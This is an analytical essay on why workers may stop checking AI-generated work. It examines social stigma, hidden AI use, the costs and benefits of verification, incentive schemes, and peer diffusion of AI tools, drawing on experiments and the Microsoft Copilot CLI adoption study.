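Most of these studies measure what people think of AI users. The Upwork experiment shows a change in workers' behaviour, but it made visible only their reliance on AI, not their checking of its output. The workers also had little to check, since they had no source to open and could only look at the blurred picture again.

Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible do not seem to have taken more care once it disagreed with them. After the AI's answer appeared, they took no longer than the other workers and were no better at telling good advice from bad. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, which otherwise took about 21 seconds, but those answers were no more accurate.

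Almog used a simulation to show that being seen had much the same effect on accuracy as ignoring some of the AI's advice at random. Among workers whose reliance was private, Almog cancelled a random 14% of switches, which reduced their reliance to the level of the visible group. Their average gain from the AI's advice fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, close to the visible group's actual gain of 20.3.

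Even so, such restraint could reduce unchecked AI work. Suppose the analyst has AI write 100 paragraphs a month and checks half of them. If she cuts her use of AI by 14% and still checks half, the number of unchecked paragraphs falls from 50 to 43. Whether her reports improve depends on how well she writes the other 14 paragraphs herself. On Upwork, relying less on AI made the work worse, because no worker was as accurate alone as the AI. It could improve the work in tasks where people outperform AI.

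Unlike most teammates, the observer in the experiment was also an evaluator with influence over future pay, but that difference may not matter much. *Barriers to AI Adoption* describes a companion experiment with the same task, in which people took less AI advice out of concern for how others saw them, even when those opinions had no effect on their earnings. Taking less advice lowered their chance of a bonus. Almog also cites a study in which physicians thought colleagues who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills.

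A more serious difference is that the Upwork workers gained nothing by working fast. The specialist saw their accuracy and sometimes their reliance on AI, but not how long they took, and they had no faster colleagues to keep up with. The analyst's teammates do notice when she finishes, so if she writes more of the report herself to avoid looking dependent on AI, she may look slow. The experiment shows that making reliance visible can restrain it when workers are under no pressure to be fast. It doesn't show which concern would affect workers more in an office where they worry about looking both dependent and slow.

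### Hiding AI use instead of reducing it

The software recorded every switch the Upwork workers made, so they could seem less reliant on AI only by relying on it less. The analyst has the easier option of continuing to use AI without mentioning it.

The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 participants. Trust fell whenever someone disclosed using AI, whether an instructor had used it for grading or a job applicant for a cover letter. USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?* reports that workers are less open about AI when they mistrust their organisation. Jessica Reif told PsyPost, in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, that industry surveys suggesting people hide their AI use partly prompted her research.

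Hiding AI use can weaken colleagues' checks. Suppose a teammate reads the analyst's report before it goes to clients. He believes she copied the figures from company filings, so he focuses on her argument. If he had known AI supplied the figures, he might have checked them against the filings. She cannot ask him to do so without revealing that she used AI, and her manager cannot set aside time to check AI drafts that nobody admits to using.

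Secrecy also stops the team from learning about the tool. The analyst cannot warn her teammates about a false figure in an AI draft while pretending not to use AI. They still see her finish in two days and may conclude that competent people work that fast. The stigma could then add to the pressure to work quickly while hiding the AI use behind it.

People who hide their AI use have a reason to check its output carefully. An analyst might check her sources more closely than a colleague who uses AI openly, because a company filing invented by the AI could expose her. Or she might focus on removing phrases that sound like a chatbot and leave in a plausible but false revenue figure. The experiments on stigma measure trust, hiring and ratings, so they don't show which response is more common.

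### When most of the team uses AI

If the penalty comes mainly from people who do not use AI, it should shrink as such people become rarer. The hiring experiment by Reif and colleagues gives some support for this, since the people who avoided hiring AI users were non-users themselves.

An employer's attitude may also matter. According to Blizovsky, the loss of trust in the studies by Meyers, Briker and Bigman persisted when the organisation merely allowed AI, but shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the organisation explicitly encouraged it. Tangermann writes that employees lose trust even in workplaces that encourage AI, but Blizovsky's account is more specific about the effect of policy. A loss that is not statistically significant may still exist, and encouragement from an employer is different from seeing every colleague use the tool.

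The Upwork evaluators' scores give reason to doubt that familiarity with AI is enough to remove the stigma. All of the evaluators had used the AI, but they still marked down people who relied on it more. Of the 70 whose scores showed a statistically clear response to reliance, 69 penalised it. In a team where everyone drafts with AI, the stigma might likewise shift from using it to depending on it too heavily, which would fit well with the view that colleagues restrain reliance.

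Some employers now object specifically to careless use. Tangermann mentions a chief executive who threatened to fire the next person to send an unedited ChatGPT message, and another who banned AI-generated text from internal communications. A rule against unedited text comes closer to discouraging unreviewed delegation than a general suspicion of AI does. But it catches only what a reader can notice, so a well-written report with a false figure would pass.

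Elsewhere, workers want to be seen using AI. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that employees feel this pressure even when the tools slow them down, and that some lie about how much AI has helped. The Meta leaderboard that Fortune described also gives heavy users status.

The model in *Barriers to AI Adoption* allows for this reversal. If evaluators reward reliance on AI, *λ* becomes negative and the cut-off for switching rises above the AI's accuracy, *κ*. With *κ* = 0.85 and *λ* = −0.05, the cut-off is 0.90, so a worker who is 88% sure of her answer gives it up for one that is 85% likely to be right. In a workplace that admires heavy AI use, being watched would lead people to accept AI answers they would have rejected in private.

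## The case that workers would check less anyway

Suppose the analyst works alone from home. She and her teammates never see each other's reports, so she has no pace to match and nobody to impress with her independence. She may still drop the source check, because it takes a day and usually finds nothing, and the firm and its clients bear most of the loss if she misses a wrong figure. As the AI makes fewer mistakes, the check becomes even less likely to find one.

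On this account, checking declines because it takes more effort than it is worth to the worker. Colleagues or psychological biases could speed up the decline, but it would happen without them.

### A worker who weighs the cost of checking

Huang and colleagues model a single worker with a single task. She can do it by hand, delegate it to AI and pass on the result unchecked, or delegate it and check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. She knows how reliable the AI is, and she picks whichever option leaves her best off after accounting for her own effort.

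In the paper's main numerical example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, so succeeding rather than failing is worth 14 to her. If the effort of doing the task by hand lowers her payoff by 2.5, delegating saves her that 2.5 but reduces the chance of success by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of 14 × 0.10 = 1.4. She comes out 1.1 ahead, so she delegates.

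Whether she then checks depends on her skill at finding errors, *a*. Let *s* be the effort she puts into checking, from 0 to 1 (in Biswas's model, *s* was the strength of social proof). If the AI has made an error, she finds it with probability 1 − 1/(1 + 2*as*), and the effort costs her *s*. After finding an error she spends 2.5 redoing the task and has a 75% chance of getting it right, so the discovery is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8. The AI is wrong 35% of the time, which makes her net gain from checking

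0.35 × 8 × [1 − 1/(1 + 2*as*)] − *s*.

When *s* is small, this is roughly 5.6*as* − *s*, which is positive only if *a* is above 1/5.6, or about 0.18. A worker less skilled than that loses from even a brief check, while a more skilled worker does best with an effort of (√(5.6*a*) − 1)/(2*a*).

A worker with *a* = 0.1 therefore delegates without checking, and her success rate falls from 75% to 65%. A worker with *a* = 1 checks with an effort of about 0.68, finds 58% of the AI's errors and repairs three-quarters of those, which raises her success rate to about 80%. Both workers have the same tool and rewards, and neither has misjudged anything.

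The employer has more at stake than the workers do. In the example, it gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure, and bears only 30% of the worker's effort cost. When the less skilled worker switches from working by hand to delegating, her value to the employer falls from 6.75 to 4.9, although she is better off. The more skilled worker's value rises from 6.75 to about 8.5. The employer would want anyone with a skill above about 0.02 to put some effort into checking delegated work. Workers with a skill between 0.02 and 0.18 skip a check that is worth doing for the firm but not for them.

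### Small differences and abrupt changes

With these numbers, checking effort rises smoothly from zero once skill passes 0.18. The abrupt changes that Huang and colleagues emphasise happen where workers switch between doing a task by hand and delegating it.

Suppose a worker is too poor at finding errors to bother checking. Delegating reduces her expected benefit from success by 1.4, so she does it only if the effort of working by hand outweighs that loss. If the effort is 1.39, she does the task herself and succeeds 75% of the time. If it is 1.41, she delegates the task unchecked and succeeds 65% of the time.

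Becoming slightly better at checking can also make the results worse. If the burden of doing the task by hand is 1.0, a worker with a checking skill of 0.35 does it herself and succeeds 75% of the time. A worker with a skill of 0.36 delegates the task, checks with an effort of about 0.76, and succeeds 74% of the time. The effort she saves makes up for the lower success rate, but her employer is slightly worse off.

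A better AI can lower a worker's success rate. Suppose a worker who is poor at checking the AI's output succeeds 75% of the time by hand. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, she does the task herself. If the AI's rate rises to 70% and she delegates without checking, she loses only 0.7 from the lower success rate, which is less than the 1.0 of effort she saves. She therefore delegates, and her success rate falls to 70%.

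Huang and colleagues apply the model to real data from one clinician reading X-rays. Over 38 cases, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions 45% of the time alone and 40% of the time with AI, while the AI alone matched them 37% of the time. They infer that the clinician detected about 9% of the AI's errors. But the exercise cannot test the model, because it assumes that the clinician made the trade-offs the model describes. Huang and colleagues also treat skill at finding errors as fixed. If people lose that skill when they stop using it, a worker who delegates for a year could drop below the level at which checking is worthwhile.

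### What faster colleagues add

The model takes the cost of the worker's time as given, but her colleagues' pace can change it. When the analyst's teammates finish in two days, every extra hour she spends on her report puts her further behind. A calculation with the same numbers illustrates the possible effect, though it is not a result from Huang and colleagues.

Suppose a faster team pace makes all of a worker's time 1.5 times as costly. Doing the task by hand now costs 3.75 instead of 2.5, and a checking effort of *s* costs 1.5*s*. Finding an error is worth only 14 × 0.75 − 3.75 = 6.75, because she then has to redo the task at the higher cost. Checking is worthwhile only if 0.35 × 6.75 × 2*a* exceeds 1.5, so the skill she needs rises from about 0.18 to about 0.32.

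| Skill at finding errors | Checking effort, usual pace | Success rate | Checking effort, faster pace | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 65% | 0 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 69% | 0 | 65% |
| 1 | 0.68 | 80% | 0.39 | 76% |

The worker in the middle row stops checking. The best checker still checks, but with much less effort, and the weakest had already stopped.

The faster pace also affects people who were still working by hand. For a worker who is bad at checking AI output, the burden of doing the task by hand rises from 1.0 to 1.5. Unchecked delegation becomes worthwhile above 1.4, so she switches to it, and her success rate falls from 75% to 65%. Huang and colleagues find something similar when they give workers a fixed time budget. Some who would have avoided AI no longer have time to do the task by hand, so they delegate it without checking the result.

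Peer pressure and the burden of checking on the individual worker can therefore be parts of the same explanation. Pressure from colleagues makes it harder for her to spare time for checking, so she checks less, as she would if checking became more burdensome for any other reason. She doesn't have to copy anyone or believe that skipping the check is safe.

This suggests a way to tell the effect of pace from that of social proof. If the firm made correct work worth 1.5 times as much to her, the skill she needs would return to 0.18, because everything in her calculation would have grown in proportion. So if she stopped checking because of pace, better rewards for accuracy or more time should get her to start again, but the same changes might do much less if she stopped because her teammates had.

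### Why less checking can be the right response

So far the decline in checking has looked like a loss, but sometimes it is a gain. A check is worth doing when

error rate × chance of catching the error × damage > cost of the check.

Suppose a check costs $30 of the analyst's time and catches half of all errors, and an uncaught error does $1,000 of damage. The check is then worth doing only if the AI gets more than 6% of reports wrong. At an error rate of 10%, the check prevents $50 of damage on average. If the AI improves until only 2% of reports are wrong, the check prevents $10, and she should spend the time on something else.

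Long before AI, factories had to decide whether checking was worth the cost. Baudin (2017) describes a rule that W. Edwards Deming, an expert on quality control, proposed in 1986. The factory divides the cost of inspecting one piece by the cost of accepting a defective one. If the share of defective pieces is above the result, it inspects every piece, and if the share is below, it inspects none.

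*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who chooses how long to check the AI's drafts. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and someone loses ten hours if it is missed. Checking then saves time overall only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. The best checking time is about 12 minutes when 10% of drafts contain an error and about 4 minutes when 2% do.

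Whether the AI's error rate is 10% or 2%, the worker lets errors through in 0.85% of drafts. She uses the AI's improvement to save time, and the finished work becomes more accurate only if the AI keeps improving after she has stopped checking altogether. No more errors reach clients than before, though a manager who saw her checking time fall by two-thirds might suspect carelessness.

Workers who check AI output less can put the time they save into more work. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides a limited amount of effort among projects. If she judges the AI accurately, she spends less effort on each project as it improves, takes on more projects, and produces more successful work in total.

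People spend less time on a judgment when an AI reports high confidence in its answer, even with no colleagues around. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid 1,501 people online to judge whether statements were true, with bonuses for accuracy. Participants saw the AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and spent about 40% less time on a statement when that estimate was 100% than when it was 50%.

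Participants could have made even less effort and been right more often by simply accepting the AI's answer on statements where it was confident. The best arrangement, which left those statements to the AI and gave people the uncertain ones, was right about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI alone. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, even the best division of labour would barely beat leaving everything to the AI.

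This is good evidence that people can check less for sensible reasons and without peer pressure. But the participants had AI estimates that the researchers had adjusted, so that statements rated 90% likely to be true were true about 90% of the time. The analyst lacks that advantage, because a draft report usually comes with no such number and a false revenue figure looks as certain as a correct one.

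### Knowing when to stop

To stop checking at the right moment, the analyst has to know how often the AI is wrong. In Lijo's example, she would need to check 352 drafts without finding an error before she could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.85%. After forty clean reports, she could rule out only error rates above about 7%. Her attention may fade through habituation long before she has enough evidence to justify checking less.

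If nine analysts each checked forty similar reports from the same tool and found no errors, together they would have enough evidence to stop checking. It would then be reasonable for a teammate to stop too, provided the others had really done the checks.

Trusting the AI too much does more harm than trusting it too little. Suppose it makes errors in 10% of drafts and a worker believes it does so in only 1%. On Lijo's numbers, she appears to save about 12 minutes per draft, but once someone has dealt with the errors she missed, the draft has taken 33 minutes longer than if she had known the true rate. Overestimating the error rate tenfold would waste only 7 minutes. In Qi and Wang's model, a better AI can even make results worse when workers overrate it, because they reduce their effort by more than the improvement justifies.

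Lijo tested the effect of misplaced trust on an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs written by another AI. The reviewer could look up nine figures, and its instructions gave a cost for each lookup and each missed error. In one test, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of briefs went out with a wrong figure. An AI that follows the costs in its instructions is a poor guide to how people behave, but the result shows that a false belief about reliability can be enough to reduce checking without any social influence.

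### Paying people to look for rare errors

A firm that wants more checking than its workers choose to do could pay them for accuracy, but this becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Suppose checking a report takes effort that an analyst values at $5 and catches half of all errors. If the AI gets 10% of reports wrong, checking raises her chance of a correct report by 5 percentage points, so she needs a bonus of at least $100 per correct report to make it worthwhile. If the AI gets 1% wrong, she needs at least $1,000.

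Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under any payment rule that depends only on accuracy, the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes related research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who conclude that a rational firm might accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

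Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in the drafts. If the firm puts an error into 5% of drafts and pays $200 for each one corrected, an analyst who catches half of them when she checks expects to earn 0.05 × 0.5 × $200 = $5 per draft checked. That makes checking worth her effort however accurate the AI becomes. But the planted errors need to look like the AI's own mistakes, or she may learn to spot only the planted ones.

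Experiments suggest that people respond to rewards. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who could earn money for accuracy sought and followed AI advice less often and were right more often. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that people without a suitable incentive tend to accept AI recommendations even where their own judgement would do better. Bonuses that varied with how much human judgement could add improved results, but made the work more mentally demanding, and participants completed fewer tasks. A firm that pays for careful checking may therefore have to accept slower work.

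Many people also say they check selectively. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 51% of participants said they verified AI output depending on the situation, 38% said they always did, and 11% said they never did. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of respondents said high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check. These answers are consistent with workers weighing the time and effort a check takes against the harm it might prevent, though people may overstate how often they check.

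### Rare disasters, shared errors and other people's losses

The argument for fewer checks depends on a good estimate of the damage errors do, which is hard to get from experience when the worst errors are rare. Suppose the AI gets 2% of reports wrong. Nearly all of these errors do $100 of damage, but one in a thousand does $1 million. The average damage is then about $1,100 per error, so a check that catches half of the errors saves $11 per report and is worth doing if it costs $8. But the million-dollar error appears only once in 50,000 reports. An analyst who relies on her own experience will estimate the damage at $100 per error, value the check at $1 per report, and stop checking.

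An average can be correct and still hide a serious risk. A small firm might survive ten thousand losses of $100 spread over many years but not a single loss of $1 million, though the total is the same. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) simulates a system that switches between human and AI control. When human control became more expensive, people were in control less of the time, and both incidents and bursts of incidents became more common. In some settings, the quality of the final result rose anyway, so a firm that tracked only final quality could miss the growing risk.

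This doesn't mean that people should check everything. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary of their work, Bastani and Cachon favour AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know what to check. The analyst might check every figure that clients trade on and leave the company history unread.

The formula also treats each report separately, although many people may be using the same AI. Suppose 100 analysts each write one report a day, with a 1% chance of a wrong figure that would do $1,000 of damage. If the errors are independent, about one report is wrong on a typical day. If they all come from the same flaw in the tool, all 100 reports are wrong on about one day in a hundred, and none are wrong on the other days. The average damage is $1,000 a day in both cases, but the shared flaw causes losses of $100,000 in a single day.

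Shared errors also make each check more valuable to the firm. A check that would catch the flaw half the time saves an average of $5 on the analyst's own report but costs $8, so she skips it. But if she could warn the other 99 analysts in time, the same check would save the firm an average of $500. The firm would need someone to check, though not all 100 analysts, and none of them gains enough from her own report to volunteer.

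Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using a second AI to check the first can create false confidence if both systems share the same blind spots. If both misread company accounts in the same way, the second AI's approval adds little evidence that the figures are right. So before a firm replaces human checks with automated ones, it needs to know which errors the two systems share as well as how accurate each one is.

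The most serious weakness in the argument is that the person who decides whether to check often bears little of the damage from errors. In the earlier example, a $30 check that catches half of all $1,000 errors is worth doing whenever more than 6% of reports are wrong. If the analyst bears only a tenth of the damage, an error costs her $100, and the check is worth her time only if more than 60% are wrong. If the AI improves from 20% wrong to 10%, the check is still worth doing for the firm and its clients together, but she has no private reason to do it at either rate.

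Catalini and colleagues make the same argument about companies, which can gain from using unchecked AI while much of the risk falls on others. They propose liability rules that would make companies bear more of the losses they cause. Such rules would give a company a reason to want AI work checked, but the analyst would still need her own reason to check it.

Peer pressure widens the gap between her interests and everyone else's. If faster teammates make her value her time 1.5 times as much, the check costs her the equivalent of $45, and she would do it only if more than 90% of reports were wrong. If the firm still loses only $30 worth of her time, the check is still worth doing for the firm and its clients together when more than 6% of reports are wrong.

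## Does AI use spread from colleague to colleague?

The three accounts apply to the analyst only once she has started using AI. In the story, she starts because two teammates did. If people instead start using AI because their employer promotes it or because it suits their work, unreviewed delegation doesn't begin with colleagues, though colleagues could still affect how much people check AI's output later.

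Workers are much more likely to start using an AI tool when their colleagues already use it, but it is harder to show that the colleagues are the reason.

### How new tools spread

Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) is the classic account of how people adopt new things. Henley (2026), in *You probably use AI because your colleagues use AI*, summarises its argument that mass communication can tell people a tool exists, but seeing someone they trust use it successfully does more to make them try it. Impersonal messages can still work. Researchers found that a newsletter about programming tools, posted in Google's restrooms, got developers to try them.

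In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed that each person has a threshold, the share of others who must adopt something before that person does. If *r*ₜ is the share who have adopted by week *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, then the share a week later is

*r*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*r*ₜ).

If a team of ten engineers has thresholds of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, the engineer with a threshold of zero adopts the tool first, which brings the share to 10%. The second engineer then adopts, bringing it to 20%, and after ten weeks the whole team uses the tool. If the second engineer's threshold were 20% instead of 10%, adoption would stop after the first engineer, because one user would not be enough to persuade anyone else. Someone who saw only the results might think that one team was full of enthusiasts and the other full of sceptics, although nine of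 the ten engineers have the same thresholds in both.

Thresholds don't explain why a colleague's choice should matter. One possible reason is that the choice carries information. Suppose a new tool is as likely to be useful as useless, and a short trial gives the right answer 70% of the time. Engineers each try the tool and decide in turn whether to adopt it, seeing the earlier decisions but not the trial results behind them. An engineer whose evidence is evenly balanced follows her own trial result.

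If the first two engineers adopt the tool, the third can infer that both of their trials went well. Even if her own trial goes badly, two good results outweigh one bad one, so she adopts it too. The fourth engineer and everyone after her are in the same position. Economists call this an informational cascade. A hundred people may end up using the tool because two trials went well, and if the tool is useless, there is still a 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% chance that the first two trials will both go well.

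An AI tool's popularity can therefore be weaker evidence of its value than it seems. It is even weaker evidence that the output doesn't need checking, because a short trial may show that the tool saves time without showing how often it gets a figure wrong.

### Learning from colleagues and feeling obliged

A teammate can show the analyst that a tool works, or make her worry about how she will look if she doesn't use it. Either might lead her to start using AI, but the reason could affect how she checks its output. A teammate who shows her the tool may also tell her where it tends to fail, but if she uses it out of obligation, she mainly needs people to see her using it.

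Records of who uses a tool cannot show whether people use it because they feel safe or because they are afraid. In LeadDev's *AI-coding agents spread through peer pressure, not mandates* (2026), the psychologist Cat Hicks contrasts a workplace where widespread use makes a tool feel safe to try with one where people fear looking foolish or angering their boss. She notes that adoption figures from the two workplaces look identical in the short term.

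*Beyond Training* (2025) reports interviews with ten users of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Six had learned to use it mainly from other people, and none preferred formal training. One picked up a useful prompt by noticing a colleague's mistake in a group chat. The study also quotes the words "It was peer pressure", so AI use may have spread through pressure as well as learning.

Microsoft researchers writing in *Harvard Business Review* found that heavy AI users were more likely to describe their local peers as highly influential. PEX Network's *Why leadership matters for AI adoption but trusted colleagues may matter more* gives the figures as 88% of employees in the top quarter for AI use and 50% in the bottom quarter. This is consistent with colleagues spreading AI use, but heavy users may also talk about AI more and so notice their colleagues' influence more. A colleague can be "highly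 influential" by teaching someone or by making them feel left behind.

### The Microsoft rollout

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) uses activity logs, so it does not have to rely on people's explanations of their own behaviour. It studies the adoption of GitHub Copilot CLI among tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft between 5 January and 29 April 2026. Copilot CLI is an AI agent that takes typed instructions and does programming work with some independence. The engineers had already had other forms of Copilot for years, so the study shows who moved to a more independent tool rather than who took up AI for the first time.

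Murphy-Hill and colleagues left out anyone who had used Copilot CLI before January. They also left out people with current or past access to Claude Code, a competing agent made by Anthropic, because those engineers faced a different choice. Each week, they recorded which of the remaining engineers opened Copilot CLI for the first time. They then looked at whether three kinds of colleague had used it in the previous 14 days:

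- **Reviewer peers** had exchanged at least three code reviews with the engineer in the 13 weeks before the rollout.
- **Skip-level peers** reported up to the same manager's manager.
- **The direct manager** was the engineer's own boss.

Engineers were more likely to start using the tool when any of these colleagues used it. The table compares engineers who had at least one user in a given group of colleagues with engineers who had none in that group.

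| Who had used Copilot CLI | Odds of trying it | Odds of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of skip-level peers | 216% higher | 66% higher |
| A quarter or more of reviewer peers | 54% higher | Similar rise |
| Direct manager | 82% higher | 22% higher |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose an engineer whose skip-level peers do not use the tool has a 2% chance of trying it in a given week. The odds are 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.020. Odds that are 216% higher are 3.16 times as large, or about 0.064, which is a chance of about 6%. If those chances stayed the same for 16 weeks, 28% of engineers whose skip-level peers do not use the tool would try it, compared with 63% of those whose skip-level peers do. That is a large gap, but more than a third of the second group would still not have tried the tool.

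Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted engineers as continuing if they used the tool on at least 5 of the 14 days from first use. Engineers' own work and habits also mattered for continued use. Those who created two or more pull requests per week before the rollout had 31% higher odds of continuing than those who created none. Engineers who had already used Copilot in their code editor were more likely to try the new tool but less likely to continue, perhaps because they could go back to a familiar alternative.

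Colleagues' use predicted continued use, though less strongly than it predicted a first try. Daniel Russo, a software engineering researcher quoted by LeadDev, sums up the difference as "Trying is social; staying is about fit." This slightly oversimplifies it, because the 66% figure for skip-level peers is still larger than the 31% figure for busy programmers.

### What adopters produced

The same study also bears on whether AI users raise a team's visible output. Murphy-Hill and colleagues looked at active engineers who used Copilot CLI or Claude Code in the first week of the rollout. They estimated how much these engineers would have produced without the tools, based on the output of engineers who never used either. The adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than that estimate (95% interval: 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference small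 enough to be chance.

These early adopters chose to start, so they may have differed from other engineers in ways that also raised their output. To test this, Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the calculation as if the rollout had begun in October 2025. The difference was −1.1%, indistinguishable from zero, so the adopters' output had not already been rising relative to that of other engineers. But the adopters could still have begun more productive projects in January.

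If the tools caused the whole increase, a colleague who used to merge five pull requests a week would now merge about six. Teammates could see the extra one in the project's records, but they could not tell from the count whether its author had read the code. The study did not measure checking. The count is also an imperfect measure of output, because people can raise it by splitting work into smaller pieces.

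Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that they work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot CLI. They say that they were under no explicit pressure but that their position may have shaped the study.

### Why influence is hard to prove

Colleagues can start using a tool at about the same time without influencing one another. People who like new technology may choose to work together, a tendency that sociologists call homophily. Colleagues also share projects, and a project full of repetitive code gives all of them a reason to try an AI agent. And they share managers, who may recommend the tool to everyone at once.

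Higher AI use in one group can misleadingly suggest that it spread between colleagues. In a hypothetical example, engineers in two groups pay no attention to which tools their colleagues use. A director demonstrates an AI agent to one group, and each engineer who has not started using it has a 10% chance of starting each week. The other group sees no demonstration, and the weekly chance is 2%. After three weeks, about 27% of the first group and 6% of the second have started.

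In the fourth week, an engineer in the first group who has not yet used the tool still has a 10% chance of starting, compared with 2% in the second group. Her odds of starting are 444% higher, and many more of her colleagues use it. A researcher who did not know about the demonstration could mistake this difference for a peer effect twice as large as the biggest one in the Microsoft study, even though nobody copied a colleague.

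Murphy-Hill and colleagues adjust for some of these alternative explanations but not all:

| Alternative explanation | Do the controls deal with it? |
|---|---|
| A company-wide announcement makes more people start that week | Yes, because they adjust for the week |
| One division is always keener on AI than another | Yes, because they adjust for the division |
| Busy programmers or existing AI users work together | Largely, because they adjust for earlier pull requests and earlier use of Copilot |
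| People with an unmeasured taste for new tools work together | No |
| One division starts promoting the tool in March | No, because they adjust only for lasting differences between divisions |
| A senior manager promotes it to one group within a division | No |
| A team starts a project that suits the tool | No |

Murphy-Hill et al. follow only engineers who have not yet started using AI and count their coworkers' use in the previous fortnight, so an engineer's own use cannot have prompted the coworkers' earlier use.

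Engineers' use of the tool was linked much more strongly to use by skip-level peers, some of whom they may barely know, than to use by the people whose code they regularly reviewed. This is a reason for caution, because we would expect the opposite if engineers mainly copied what they saw. LeadDev suggests that engineers take wide adoption as a sign of what the organisation values. A simpler possibility is that their shared senior manager encouraged the whole group to try the tool.

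The two groups may also differ in size, which complicates the comparison. For example, a quarter of the group could mean one of four reviewers or ten of forty skip-level peers. Murphy-Hill and colleagues say they cannot separate peer influence from homophily, the tendency of similar people to associate with each other. Shared managers and projects probably inflate the figures too, so the true effect of colleagues is likely smaller than 216%, though the study cannot show by how much.

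Researchers could test this better by giving a tool to randomly chosen people in some teams and checking whether their colleagues took it up more often than people in other teams. Who had AI-using colleagues would then be random, so neither friendship nor a keen director could explain the result.

### A trial that gave out AI at random

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) came close to such a test. It reports a trial with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the workers, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which builds AI into email, documents and meetings. But the trial did not randomise how many of a worker's colleagues had licences, so comparisons between workers with many and few licensed colleagues have the same problems as the Microsoft study.

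In this trial, workers' use of Copilot was only weakly linked to whether their close colleagues had licences. Workers' habits before the trial explained 11.8% of the variation in how regularly they used Copilot, and adding the share of close colleagues with licences raised that only to 11.9%. The average worker with a licence used Copilot in 41% of weeks. Even by the larger estimate, moving from no licensed colleagues to the typical share, about 12%, was associated with an increase of only 0.65 percentage points in the share of weeks in which a worker used it.

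The firm mattered much more, explaining 25.6% of the variation by itself. Industry explained less than a fifth as much. Licensed workers used Copilot in an average of 6.3% of weeks at the firm with the least use and 75% at the firm with the most. Dillon and colleagues suggest that training and management practices may account for some of the gap, but did not measure either.

These results may be compatible with those from Microsoft. More than 90% of licensed workers tried Copilot at least once, so they differed mostly in how often they used it, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues found weaker links with continued use than with a first try. A colleague with a licence may never have used Copilot. Workers also have little chance to notice when a colleague uses AI to summarise an inbox, whereas engineers who exchange code may see or hear how the other person wrote it.

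Dillon and colleagues also tested whether Copilot changed people's work more when their colleagues had it. Workers received licences at random whether they had many licensed colleagues or few, so the researchers could measure the tool's effect in each group without bias. Access cut weekly email time by 1.4 hours in the first group and 1.2 hours in the second. It cut the completion time of documents that several people edited by about 54 hours in the first group and 18 in the second. But none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant.

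The trial could easily have missed a team effect, because even in the group with more licensed colleagues, only 37% of a worker's close colleagues had licenses on average. It is therefore weak evidence about a team like the analyst's, where everyone else already drafts with AI.

### Managers and employers

Employers can get a whole office to take up AI at once. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. Most employers encouraged chatbot use, many provided their own chatbots, and training was common. These efforts raised adoption and narrowed the gaps in adoption between demographic groups. If an employer trains everyone on one floor in the same month, AI use will rise among colleagues who sit near each other even if they never discuss it.

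US survey data also suggest that employers influence AI use. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) analysed survey answers collected from more than 30,000 employees between 2023 and early 2026. Employees who said their organisation had communicated a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI at least a few times a week, after adjustment for demographics and other workplace features. Trust in leadership had a much smaller independent link to frequent use, of 1.6 points for a typical difference in trust.

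Frequent users may simply be more likely to notice a strategy. Makridis calls the analysis descriptive. It does not adjust for colleagues' use, so some of the 27 points could come from employees who learned from one another after the strategy got a few of them started. Employees who thought it at least somewhat likely that technology would eliminate their jobs within five years were also 9 to 15 points more likely to use AI frequently. Fear may have led them to use it, or may have come from seeing what it can do.

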